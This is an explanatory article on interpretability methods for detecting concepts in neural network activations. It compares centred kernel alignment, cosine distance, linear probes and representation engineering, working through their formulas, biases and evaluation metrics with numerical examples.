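# Similarity measures and probes compared as ways to detect concepts in neural networks

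## What does it mean to detect a concept inside a neural network?

Detecting a concept inside a neural network means using the numbers the network computes while processing an input to decide whether that input has a property people can label, such as being a true statement, a favourable review or a dangerous request. Researchers look inside the network partly because its output alone can mislead. *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) notes that language models sometimes output falsehoods even when they apparently have the right information. Another reason is to save computation. *What are They Thinking?* (Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues, 2026) seeks detectors that need little enough computation to run alongside a model in ordinary use, many concepts at a time.

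*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a concept as a reusable unit of information that can be identified across contexts, even if people have no name for it. In practice, detection covers a narrower range of concepts, because someone has to label the examples.

### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A neural network computes in steps called layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and produces another. The list that a layer produces for one input, or for one piece of an input, is called an activation. An activation is a vector, a point in a space with as many dimensions as the list has entries. The input and the weights the network learned in training determine its values.

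Much of the work on concepts concerns transformers, the architecture behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a starting vector called an embedding. The vectors then pass through the layers, each of which has two parts. Attention moves information from one token's position to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither part replaces the vector it receives; each adds its own output to it. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez and colleagues write the update at layer ℓ in this form:

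h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention output(ℓ) + MLP output(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the activation after layer ℓ. It equals the embedding plus everything that the layers up to ℓ have added. This running sum is called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a communication channel. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, but the stream itself does no processing. What one layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. A concept that forms at layer 10 may therefore still be readable at layer 20, which is one reason there is no simple answer to where a concept is located.

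The stream has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Llama-3-8B, one of the models that Abdelwahab and colleagues studied, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per token at each layer, so a ten-token sentence yields about 1.3 million numbers. There is no special reason to expect any single number to mean something. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole space, along with the matrices that interact with it, without changing what the model does. Researchers therefore usually look for concepts in directions in the space rather than in single coordinates.

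Most methods need one vector per input, but the model produces one for each token in a sentence. Researchers commonly either take the activation at the last token, which in these models is the only position with access to the whole text, or average the activations over all tokens. This choice can affect the results. A layer's representation of the dataset is a matrix with one row for each input's vector. For 1,000 sentences in Llama-3-8B, the matrix has 1,000 rows and 4,096 columns.

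### How a concept becomes data

Nothing inside a neural network is labeled "truth", so researchers specify what they mean by it using positive examples, which have the property, and negative examples, which lack it.

Marks and Tegmark built a dataset from the template "The city of [city] is in [country]", with one true statement and one false one for each large city. "The city of Sevastopol is in Ukraine" counts as true, and "The city of Baghdad is in China" counts as false. They drew each false country about as often as it appeared in the true statements. Many large cities are in China, so if they had drawn the false countries evenly from the whole list, most statements ending in "China" would have been true, and a detector could have scored well by picking out that word.

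Other giveaways are harder to remove. On these city statements, truth correlates strongly (r = 0.85) with the probability that the language model LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text, so a detector of plausible wording would look like a detector of truth. Marks and Tegmark added a second dataset with "not" in every statement. The correlation in that dataset is negative (r = −0.63), because the model gives "France" a higher probability than any other country after "The city of Paris is not in".

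Some concepts don't fit a simple template, so their examples have to be matched more loosely. For ambition, Abdelwahab and colleagues used passages from Project Gutenberg books as models of sentence structure and had a language model write pairs of texts with similar structure, only one of which shows the concept. In one pair, the positive example is '"I aim to reach a million followers this year," announced Jake confidently' and its partner is '"I need the followers to see this," posted Sarah with certainty'. A prompted classifier then relabelled every text, and the researchers kept only the pairs whose two labels differed, which left 11,854 examples. The paired sentences share a shape and a topic but not many words, so a detector might still learn to respond partly to verbs like "aim" and "reach". *AxBench* (2025), a benchmark for concept detection and steering, applies similar automation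 to 500 concepts, with a language model generating examples from a short description of each.

The labels determine what a detector can find, however it is built. Marks and Tegmark, for example, define truth as the factual correctness of plain, uncontroversial statements, which excludes honesty in conversation and correct answers to questions. They also concede that their dataset cannot separate "true" from "commonly believed", because every true statement in it is both.

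### Three different jobs

People who say that they have "found" a concept in a network may have done any of three things.

Localisation means finding where the network represents or forms the concept. The location may be a layer, a component such as one attention unit, a token position or a direction in activation space. One way to find it is to change activations and measure the effect on the output. Marks and Tegmark ran a model on a false statement that Chicago is in Canada, replaced a single activation with the corresponding one from a run about Toronto, and measured how far the model's answer moved from "false" towards "true". They repeated this for every position and layer to map which activations affected the answer.

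Anyone who wants to install a detector, or to alter the model's behaviour by changing its activations, has to select a layer, so they need a ranking of the layers from best to worst. Building and testing a detector at every layer would produce one, but this is slow. Much of the interest in faster measures comes from the hope of avoiding that work.

Detecting a concept requires a score for each new input, and a yes-or-no answer also requires a threshold. The detectors of Abdelwahab and colleagues output a number between 0 and 1, and a value above 0.5 counts as "present".

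The literature often treats detecting a concept as the same thing as locating where the network forms or uses it. Barez and colleagues observe that in work on probes and steering, "localisation" usually means selecting the layer or token position that works best. The difference matters because the residual stream carries information forward through the layers, so a concept can be easiest to read many layers after the network formed it. A detector can also work well at a place that contributes nothing to the model's behaviour.

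### Concepts as directions, and the four methods

Much of this work relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept corresponds to a direction φ in activation space. If this is right, the projection of an activation h onto that direction, φᵀh, measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a multiple of φ to h shifts the model's behaviour accordingly. In the strong version of the hypothesis, all concepts are best represented this way, and an activation is roughly a weighted sum of their directions, h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … . In the weak version, some concepts are represented this way, but not necessarily all.

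Four methods for studying concepts recur in what follows.

- Centred kernel alignment (CKA) gives a score from 0 to 1 for how alike two representations arrange the same inputs.
- Cosine distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is zero when they point the same way.
- A linear probe is a linear classifier that researchers train on activations to predict the concept label, leaving the network itself unchanged.
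- Representation engineering (RepE) derives a concept direction from the activations on contrasting inputs, and uses it to read or to change the model's behaviour.

A linear probe and the usual form of RepE both produce a single direction, so they depend most on the hypothesis. CKA does not look for a direction. Definitions of RepE vary. *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025) defines it by the aim of controlling behaviour, with identifying the concept as a first step, which is the part that matters for detection.

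The weak version has good support. When Marks and Tegmark plotted LLaMA-2 activations along the two axes of greatest variation, true and false statements formed visibly separate groups in the larger models. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) showed one way this can happen, using a one-layer toy transformer trained on text in which true statements tend to occur alongside other true ones and false alongside false. The network first memorised individual facts and only much later learned to separate true from false along a line, which improved its predictions of the text that followed. Results for images are similar. In *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark on image representations, two kinds of linear classifier detected concepts as accurately as more flexible non-linear ones.

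Yao, Li and Liu (2026) argue in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that "linear" covers several related claims. One is that positive and negative examples differ by a constant shift. Another is that a weighted sum of coordinates can read out the label. The shift and the weights are both lists of numbers of the same length, but they behave differently when the coordinates change, and evidence for one claim does not automatically support the other.

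Some concepts need more than one direction. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the days of the week and the months of the year each arranged in order around a circle. By intervening on these circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, they showed that the models use them for calendar arithmetic. A circle lies in a flat plane, so the structure is still linear in one sense, but no single direction captures it. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, report curved structures in Claude 3.5 Haiku that represent the number of characters in a line of text.

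It is still unclear how much to read into such shapes. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, re-examined the weekday circle and found that it behaves like seven separate states with nothing meaningful in between. Stating a clock time moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are at least 44 degrees apart.

A yes-or-no concept can be linearly readable even when it belongs to a larger structure that is not a line, so such structures may be less of a problem for detection than they seem. If the seven days are spaced evenly on a unit circle and projected onto the direction that points at Monday, Monday scores 1, Tuesday and Sunday both score 0.62, and the other days score lower. The projection can't distinguish Tuesday from Sunday, but any threshold between 0.62 and 1 separates Monday from every other day.

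### Accuracy, AUROC and F1

Accuracy is the share of inputs that a detector classifies correctly. It depends on the threshold, and it can be high for a useless detector when one class is rare. For example, if 1 input in 100 is positive, a detector that labels every input negative is 99% accurate.

AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC in some papers) is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so it needs no threshold. Suppose three positives score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two negatives score 0.5 and 0.3. The positive scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scoring gives about 0.5. Because only the order of the scores matters, a detector can have a perfect AUROC and still misclassify half its inputs if someone sets the threshold badly.

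F1 combines two quantities. Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, and recall is the share of positives that the detector catches. F1 is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which stays low unless both are high. Take a detector that catches 80% of positives and raises a false alarm on 10% of negatives, and apply it to two test sets:

| | 100 positives, 100 negatives | 100 positives, 9,900 negatives |
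|---|---|---|
| Positives caught | 80 | 80 |
| False alarms | 10 | 990 |
| Accuracy | 85% | 89.9% |
| Precision | 0.89 | 0.07 |
| Recall | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| F1 | 0.84 | 0.14 |

The detector is the same in both columns, and so is its AUROC, provided that the new negatives resemble the old ones. Accuracy rises a little, but F1 falls sharply because false alarms now far outnumber correct detections. F1 can also be misleadingly high: on a test set with 90% positives, a detector that labels every example positive gets an F1 of 0.95. An F1 value therefore means little without the share of positives in the test set.

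## What do CKA and cosine distance measure?

CKA and cosine distance both measure how similar two things are, using the cosine of an angle. Cosine distance uses the angle between two vectors, such as the activations for two sentences. CKA uses the angle between two matrices that each record how one layer arranges a set of inputs, as Lu, Wang and colleagues explain in *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025). Both measures take little compute because they need no training. Their formulas don't include a concept, so researchers have to introduce one through their choice of what to compare.

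### Building linear CKA

Two layers that process the same n inputs produce two representations, X and Y, each with one row per input. X and Y may have different numbers of columns, and even when the numbers match, column 7 of X need not correspond to column 7 of Y. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) avoided having to match columns in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. They compared the inputs with one another within each representation, then checked whether the two sets of comparisons agreed. The calculation has four steps.

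1. Subtract from every column its own mean, so that the average activation sits at the origin.
2. Form K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. The entry in row i and column j is the inner product of activations i and j. It is positive when the two inputs lie in broadly the same direction from the average and negative when they lie in opposite directions. Both matrices are n by n, whatever the widths of the layers.
3. Multiply K and L entry by entry and add up the products. The sum is large when pairs of inputs that are alike in X are also alike in Y.
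4. Divide by the square root of the product of the sums that K and L give with themselves, so that identical arrangements score 1.

Up to a constant, the sum in step 3 is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which statisticians devised to test whether two sets of variables are independent:

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

CKA(K, L) = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(L, L))

Here tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and H = I − (1/n)11ᵀ is a matrix that does the centring, so K and L can come from raw activations. If X and Y are already centred, the same score has a second form:

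CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖²_F / (‖XᵀX‖_F · ‖YᵀY‖_F)

The Frobenius norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This version compares columns instead of rows, which is faster when there are more inputs than dimensions.

Take four inputs, A to D, to which one layer gives the activations (6, 3), (6, 1), (2, 3) and (2, 1). The mean is (4, 2), and centring leaves (2, 1), (2, −1), (−2, 1) and (−2, −1). Suppose that the centred activations in a second layer are (1, 2), (1, −2), (−1, 2) and (−1, −2). The inner products are:

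| Pair | First layer (K) | Second layer (L) |
|---|---|---|
| Each input with itself | 5 | 5 |
| A and B | 3 | −3 |
| A and C | −3 | 3 |
| A and D | −5 | −5 |
| B and C | −5 | −5 |
| B and D | −3 | 3 |
| C and D | 3 | −3 |

The four self-pairs contribute 4 × 25 = 100 to the sum of products. The products for the other six pairs sum to 14, and each pair appears twice in the matrix, so the total is 100 + 2 × 14 = 128. Comparing each layer with itself gives 272, so CKA is 128/272, or 0.47. The Frobenius form gives the same score. The diagonal entries are 16 and 4 for XᵀX, 4 and 16 for YᵀY, and 8 and 8 for YᵀX, and all other entries are zero, so the score is (64 + 64)/(√272 × √272).

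### What the score ignores

CKA stays the same when one rotates or reflects a representation, reorders its neurons, or multiplies everything by one constant. The invariance to rotation matters because, as Elhage and colleagues pointed out, one can rotate the whole residual stream without changing what a transformer does. But stretching some directions more than others changes CKA. In the example, the second layer is the first with one axis halved and the other doubled, which lowers CKA from 1 to 0.47.

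Kornblith and colleagues wanted this sensitivity. They proved that a measure unaffected by every invertible linear transformation gives the same value for all full-rank representations with at least as many dimensions as inputs. With 1,000 sentences and 4,096 dimensions, such a measure could not distinguish between layers. The drawback is that CKA weights everything by variance. It can be written as a sum over pairs of principal components (the directions along which a representation varies most), one from X and one from Y, with each pair's agreement multiplied by how much variance the two components carry. A concept that accounts for little of a layer's variance therefore hardly affects the score.

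Other versions of CKA replace the inner product with another measure of similarity between inputs, called a kernel. The radial basis function (RBF) kernel, exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/2σ²), gives more weight to close neighbours as the bandwidth σ shrinks. Kornblith and colleagues got similar results from the linear and RBF kernels in most experiments, and the linear version became standard. RBF CKA needs more data when the bandwidth is narrow. In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024), linear CKA was stable on samples of 10,000 images, while RBF CKA with a narrow bandwidth still varied slightly more on samples of 30,000. CKNNA, a variant described in *RL's Razor* (2025), keeps the linear kernel but counts only pairs of inputs that are among each other's nearest neighbours in both representations.

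### The layer-matching test

The argument that made CKA popular was about matching layers between networks, not detecting concepts. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different random starting weights. For each layer of one copy, they looked for the most similar layer in another, reasoning that a sound measure should pick the layer at the same depth. Linear CKA did so 99.3% of the time, compared with 45.4% for linear regression and between 1.4% and 15.1% for several forms of canonical correlation analysis (CCA), the established alternative. HSIC without the normalisation reached only 22.2%, so the division in step 4 is essential. On transformers, every measure did reasonably well, with RBF CKA and one form of CCA slightly ahead.

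Later comparisons used more varied tests. In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2025) ran 24 similarity measures through six tests. One checked whether a measure can distinguish networks trained on correct labels from networks trained on random ones. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for networks that process graphs. This is a reasonable argument for preferring CKA to the other measures on text, but it doesn't show that CKA can find a concept, because all six tests compare whole representations.

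### Three ways to supply a concept

One way to use CKA is to feed the network examples of the concept and compare its layers with each other. A low CKA between two layers shows that the arrangement of the inputs changed somewhere between them. Kornblith and colleagues made this kind of comparison on a network whose layers they had repeated eight times, and found that more than half of it closely resembled the last layer. This agreed with the accuracy of classifiers trained on each layer, which stopped improving less than halfway through the network. But a rearrangement of the inputs can lower the CKA between layers even if it has little to do with the concept.

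Researchers can also run the same inputs under two conditions and compare the activations at each layer. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) did this for system prompts, the standing instructions that precede a user's text. They gave 17 models 100 queries, with and without each of 20 prompts, and counted a layer as changed if its average CKA between the two runs fell below 0.95.

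This design misses the effect of a condition that adds the same vector to every activation, because centring subtracts that vector and CKA is exactly 1. Such a constant shift is one of the things researchers mean by a linear concept, as Yao, Li and Liu pointed out, and a classifier could use it to tell the two conditions apart. Usama and Chang did find that a linear probe could identify the category of the prompt at every layer, while CKA changed at only some of them.

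The most direct way is to compare a layer with the labels themselves. This is kernel-target alignment, an idea from the early 2000s that is older than the use of CKA on neural networks. For a concept with two equally common classes, it reduces to a short formula. Code the positive examples as +1 and the negative ones as −1, and put the labels in a column y, which then has mean zero. Using y as the second representation gives

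CKA(X, y) = ‖Xᵀy‖² / (‖XᵀX‖_F · yᵀy)

Each part simplifies:

- Xᵀy adds up the activations of the n/2 positive examples and subtracts those of the n/2 negative ones. If μ₊ and μ₋ are the class means, it equals (n/2)(μ₊ − μ₋), and its squared length is (n²/4)‖μ₊ − μ₋‖².
- XᵀX equals nΣ, where Σ is the total covariance, meaning the covariance of all the activations taken together, whatever their class.
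- yᵀy equals n.

The factors of n cancel, which leaves

CKA(X, y) = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖² / (4‖Σ‖_F)

For classes of unequal size, p(1 − p) replaces the factor of one quarter, where p is the share of positives.

Kernel-target alignment is therefore the squared distance between the class means relative to how much the layer varies overall. Suppose A and B are the positive examples in the four-input case. In the first layer, the squared distance is 16 and ‖Σ‖_F is √17, so the alignment is 0.97. In the second layer, the squared distance is 4 and ‖Σ‖_F is again √17, so the alignment is 0.24. The sign of the first coordinate gives the right label in both layers.

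High dimensions make the effect stronger. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, if each class has a variance of 1 in every direction and the class means are six standard deviations apart, the two classes barely overlap, but ‖Σ‖_F is about 65 and the alignment is only 36/(4 × 65), or 0.14. This is one reason CKA and probes can disagree about a layer. It also makes a single alignment score hard to interpret without scores from other layers or from shuffled labels for comparison.

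### Bias when inputs are few

Ordinary CKA overstates similarity when there are few inputs and many dimensions. The cause is the diagonal of K and L. An input's inner product with itself is always positive, so the diagonals agree even if the two representations have nothing in common. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for the score of two unrelated random matrices with n rows and with P₁ and P₂ columns. It rearranges to

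CKA ≈ 1 / √((1 + (n + 1)/P₁)(1 + (n + 1)/P₂))

For random data in 4,096 dimensions, the formula gives these scores where the true similarity is zero:

| Inputs | Two unrelated layers | One layer and random labels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.29 | 0.005 |
| 100,000 | 0.04 | 0.0006 |

Real activations have most of their variance in far fewer directions than the layer has dimensions, so the inflation is usually smaller than this. It is also much smaller in the label case, because y has a single column. Even so, 0.03 is not negligible compared with the 0.14 for the well-separated classes above. The inflation depends on how a layer's variance is spread across directions, so it can differ between layers of equal width and distort their ranking.

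Murphy and colleagues tested the problem on real data by comparing image networks with brain recordings of people looking at the same images. When they shuffled the recordings so that these no longer matched the images, ordinary CKA barely changed, but a debiased version fell from slightly positive to zero. They recommend running both random and shuffled controls. Comparisons like those of Usama and Chang deserve the same caution because their matrices have one row per token of a single query, and an ordinary query has far fewer tokens than an activation has dimensions.

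The standard correction removes the diagonals. If K̃ and L̃ are K and L with zeros on the diagonal, the debiased HSIC is

[tr(K̃L̃) − 2 · 1ᵀK̃L̃1/(n − 2) + (1ᵀK̃1)(1ᵀL̃1)/((n − 1)(n − 2))] / (n(n − 3))

where 1 is a column of ones, so that 1ᵀK̃1 is simply the sum of all the entries of K̃. Using it in all three places in the CKA formula gives debiased CKA, which can range from −1 to 1. For the four-input example it gives −0.04 instead of 0.47, so once the self-pairs are gone there is no evidence of similarity left. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) uses the debiased version as its main measure. In its experiments, adding noise to a representation, or shuffling the inputs, made the ordinary score go up.

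Debiased CKA has an error in the opposite direction when researchers record only some of the neurons. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, show that it then underestimates similarity by a factor of roughly

1 / √((1 + (γ₁ − 1)/Q₁)(1 + (γ₂ − 1)/Q₂))

Q is the number of neurons sampled from each system, and γ is the effective dimensionality, which is low when a few directions carry most of the variance. In one of their simulations, two systems with 300 equally important dimensions match perfectly, but the formula predicts a score of only 0.40 when 200 neurons are recorded from each. Their estimator corrects for having only a sample of the inputs and neurons. Neuron sampling is a serious problem for brain recordings, which capture a small fraction of the cells. It matters less for language models, where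 researchers can read every coordinate of a layer, unless they keep only a subset to save computation.

### Outliers and error bounds

Even with many inputs, one outlying point can sharply lower linear CKA. In *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022) took two identical copies of a representation and calculated how linear CKA changes when some of the points in one copy move away in a fixed direction. As a single typical point moves farther away, the score approaches roughly √γ/n, where γ is again the effective dimensionality. With n = 10,000 inputs and γ = 100, that limit is 0.001, although the other 9,999 points have not moved. They connect this to earlier work which found that a few dominant inputs produced the large blocks of "similar" layers that CKA had shown in very wide and deep networks.

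The result also covers moving a whole class. One can push the positive examples away from the negative ones in a direction that preserves the separating plane and the margin, so the same linear classifier works as well as before, but CKA between the original and the altered copy still changes. For two classes of equal size, algebra shows that CKA's limit as the push grows is the kernel-target alignment of the original layer. In the 4,096-dimensional example, CKA would fall from 1 to 0.14 while the classes became, if anything, easier to tell apart.

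It would help to know how far an estimate is likely to be from the true value. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that CKA has no unbiased estimator at all, so corrections can reduce its bias but cannot remove it. They study a related quantity, the centred kernel distance (CKD), which uses the same three HSIC terms without dividing:

CKD² = HSIC(K, K) + HSIC(L, L) − 2 · HSIC(K, L)

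The kernels here are averages over neurons. This distance does have an unbiased estimator. If M is the number of inputs, N₁ and N₂ are the numbers of neurons sampled from the two systems, and ε = 1/M + 1/N₁ + 1/N₂, its variance is at most

C · (CKD² · ε + ε²)

The constant C depends on how extreme the neurons' responses can get. The error shrinks at a rate that doesn't depend on the dimension of the input space, so comparing networks on natural images doesn't necessarily require vastly more data than comparing them on simple patterns. Simulations with random networks, trained image networks and recordings from monkeys' visual cortex agreed with the theory.

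Xiong and colleagues advise keeping the numbers of inputs and neurons roughly equal. With 4,096 neurons on each side, increasing the inputs from 1,000 to 10,000 cuts ε from 0.0015 to 0.0006, but increasing them to 100,000 only cuts it to 0.0005. The advice applies only partly to concept detection. The bound is for CKD, which, unlike CKA, changes when the activations are rescaled, and there is no comparable bound for CKA yet. It also assumes that the neurons are a random sample from a larger population, which is not the case when someone reads a whole layer. Xiong and colleagues did not try to determine the bound's constant, so it cannot supply an error bar. They recommend getting one by bootstrapping, which means recomputing the measure on many random resamples of the inputs and neurons.

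### Cosine distance between class means

The cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v is their inner product divided by the product of their lengths, u·v/(‖u‖‖v‖). Cosine distance is one minus this number, so it reaches its maximum of 2 when the vectors point in opposite directions. It depends on the position of the origin but not on the lengths of the vectors.

The most obvious way to apply it to a concept is to measure the distance between the mean activation of the positive examples and that of the negative ones. Let m be the point halfway between the two means. If the difference between them is perpendicular to m, the cosine distance works out as

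2‖μ₊ − μ₋‖² / (4‖m‖² + ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖²)

The squared distance between the class means appears in the numerator of both CKA and cosine distance, as it does in kernel-target alignment. CKA divides it by the spread of the activations around their average. Cosine distance divides it mainly by how far that average is from the origin, which has no obvious connection to the concept. If the class means are 6 units apart, their cosine distance is 1 when their midpoint is 3 units from the origin and 0.002 when it is 100 units away.

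In language models the offset is large. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) averaged the activations for each distinct token and measured the distance from the origin to the centre of these averages. In GPT-2 this distance grew from 35 to 379 across the layers. At the last layer, a typical token's average was only 0.3 times as far from the centre as the centre was from the origin, so two unrelated tokens would have a cosine of roughly 0.9. In Gemma-2 this ratio settled at 0.6 to 0.7 in the deeper layers. Researchers call this anisotropy and usually measure it as the average cosine between random pairs of tokens. *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (2026) recounts that researchers first thought embeddings filled a narrow cone, but later found that they spread almost evenly around their own centre,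 which has drifted away from the origin.

Subtracting the overall mean removes the offset. In *Ablating Archetypes* (2026), this reduced the average cosine similarity between the centres of activation clusters from 0.362 to 0.002 in the language model Pythia-160m, and from 0.298 to about zero in the vision model DinoV2.

With only two class means, however, centring makes cosine distance uninformative. Subtracting the overall mean puts the two class means on opposite sides of the origin, so their cosine is −1 and their distance is 2, however weak or strong the concept is. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves more generally that, after centring, the average cosine among K vectors of equal length is always −1/(K − 1). Without centring, the distance between two class means depends on an arbitrary origin, so a researcher who wants to know how far apart the classes are at some layer should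 instead use the length of the difference between their means, divided by some measure of spread.

### Cosine distance between paired inputs

When each positive example has a matched negative one, researchers can instead measure the cosine distance within each pair and average over pairs. Centring does not determine the result in advance in this case. Unlike CKA between two conditions, this measure can detect a constant shift from negative to positive examples. It also responds to every other difference within a pair, including wording, so researchers need to compare the result with the distance for pairs that differ in wording but not in the concept.

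How much centring helps depends on the comparison. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) tested how well models' behaviour in word-association tasks matched the cosine similarities of their activations, and centring raised the best share of variance explained only from 0.665 to 0.691. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) studied how a language model represents demographic groups. The groups' activations were so closely aligned that the median cosine distance at one layer was 0.10. When all types of group were pooled, centring raised the correlation used to judge these distances from 0.185 to 0.301, because it put the different types on a common scale. The comparisons that mattered for the study were those within each type, and there the correlation fell slightly for all three types tested.

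A separate problem is that a few dimensions with very large values can dominate the cosine. The cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, so each dimension's contribution can be calculated. In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) calculated these contributions for 768-dimensional versions of the language models GPT-2, BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet. In two of XLNet's layers, a single dimension accounted for 99% of the average cosine between random tokens. In its last layer, one dimension had a mean of 180, while the others averaged close to zero.

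These "rogue" dimensions also determined which tokens had similar vectors, as measured by cosine. After Timkey and van Schijndel removed one dimension from layer 11 of BERT, cosines computed from the remaining 767 explained only 4.6% of the variance in the original cosines. For Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector, the figure was 99.8%. They also set each dimension to zero in turn and found that the dimensions that dominated the cosine were not the ones that most influenced the models' predictions.

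Centring removes the effect of a rogue dimension that is large but nearly constant. If the dimension also varies a lot, it still dominates cosine similarity after centring, and it can dominate linear CKA for the same reason. Timkey and van Schijndel standardised each dimension by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, which brought cosine similarity closer to human judgements of word similarity. Standardising assumes that differences in scale between dimensions carry no useful information, while CKA assumes they do.

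### Cosine distance between concept directions

Cosine distance can also compare two candidate directions for the same concept, such as the difference-in-means at neighbouring layers, or the directions obtained from two datasets. A shared offset does not distort this comparison, because it cancels when one mean is subtracted from the other. The cosine between random directions in 4,096 dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√4096, or about 0.016. A cosine of 0.3 is therefore far larger than chance would produce, even though the angle is still 73 degrees.

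Rescaling the dimensions also changes these cosines. If one coordinate doubles in size, a difference between means doubles along it, while a probe's weight on it has to halve to give the same output. The cosine between a difference-in-means and a probe's weights therefore depends partly on the units of the activations, so a low value does not prove that the two directions correspond to different concepts.

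## How do linear probes and representation engineering find a concept?

Linear probes and representation engineering both score a new input by projecting its activation onto a concept direction. This gives a score for each input, whereas kernel-target alignment gives one score for a whole layer. Probes and representation engineering choose the direction differently, and the choice matters most when the activations vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the concept.

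### The logistic-regression probe

The most common probe is logistic regression. It multiplies each coordinate of an activation h by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

p(h) = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts w and b to minimise the loss

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ [yᵢ log p(hᵢ) + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − p(hᵢ))] + α‖w‖²

where yᵢ is 1 for a positive example and 0 for a negative one. The first part is the cross-entropy, an average over the examples. An example contributes 0.05 to that average if the probe gives its correct label a probability of 95%, and 3.0 if the probability is 5%. The last term is L2 regularisation, a penalty on large weights. The researcher chooses its strength, α.

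The penalty matters because activations usually have more dimensions than researchers have examples. A hyperplane can then almost always separate the training examples perfectly, even if the labels are random. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, trained probes without a penalty for 148 visual concepts such as "dog" and "building", using 50 positive and 50 negative images for each. Every probe classified its training images perfectly, but average accuracy on new images was 81%.

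Without a penalty, separable data have no best weights. Once every example is on the correct side, doubling w and b always lowers the loss, so the weights grow without limit. Under ordinary gradient descent, their direction still approaches the maximum-margin direction, which leaves the widest gap between the classes. But Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues note that optimisers with adaptive step sizes, such as Adam, give significantly different solutions, so two researchers with the same data and loss can end up with different concept directions. Any positive α gives a single best set of weights, which depends on α. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) fixes the penalty at 0.001, while other papers try several values.

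A perfect training score is weak evidence, so researchers test probes on held-out examples. A careful design splits the data into a training set for fitting w and b, a validation set for choosing α and the layer, and a test set for the final score. Both texts of a matched pair should go into the same set, since training on a near-copy of a test example can inflate the probe's score.

Researchers also have to decide what counts as one example. *AxBench* trains its probe on individual tokens and gives each token the label of its whole text, so even "the" is labeled positive in a positive text. It then scores a new text by taking the highest score among its tokens.

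### What the weight vector means

The quantity w·h + b is the logarithm of the odds that the concept is present. If one coordinate rises by one unit and the others stay fixed, the log-odds change by that coordinate's weight. Even in a perfectly trained probe, the coordinates with large weights may not be where the network stores the concept.

Suppose a layer has two coordinates. The first averages +2 on positive examples and −2 on negative ones, and the second averages 0 on both. An unrelated property, such as sentence length, adds the same random fluctuation to both coordinates, with a variance of 9. Each coordinate also has its own independent noise, with a variance of 1. The second coordinate contains no information about the concept on its own, but it mostly consists of the shared fluctuation, so subtracting it from the first coordinate removes much of the noise. If the noise is Gaussian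 and there are plenty of examples, logistic regression gives the two coordinates weights in the ratio 10 to −9.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), following Haufe and colleagues, distinguishes filters from patterns. A filter is the direction from which a concept is easiest to read, and a pattern is the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. In the example, the filter is (10, −9) and the pattern is (1, 0), so they are 42 degrees apart. A probe's weights are a filter, so they are good for detecting whether the concept is present but a poor guide to how it changes the activations.

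### Difference-in-means, discriminant analysis and whitening

The simplest estimate of the pattern is the difference-in-means:

Δμ = μ₊ − μ₋

Difference-in-means requires two averages and no optimisation. The examples need labels but don't have to come in pairs. If they do, averaging the differences within pairs gives the same vector. A yes-or-no detector also needs a threshold, and *A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) gets one by keeping Δμ fixed and fitting only the constant b with logistic regression. Logistic regression with a very strong penalty also gives the direction of Δμ. With equally common classes, w approaches Δμ/(8α) as α grows, so its length shrinks towards zero.

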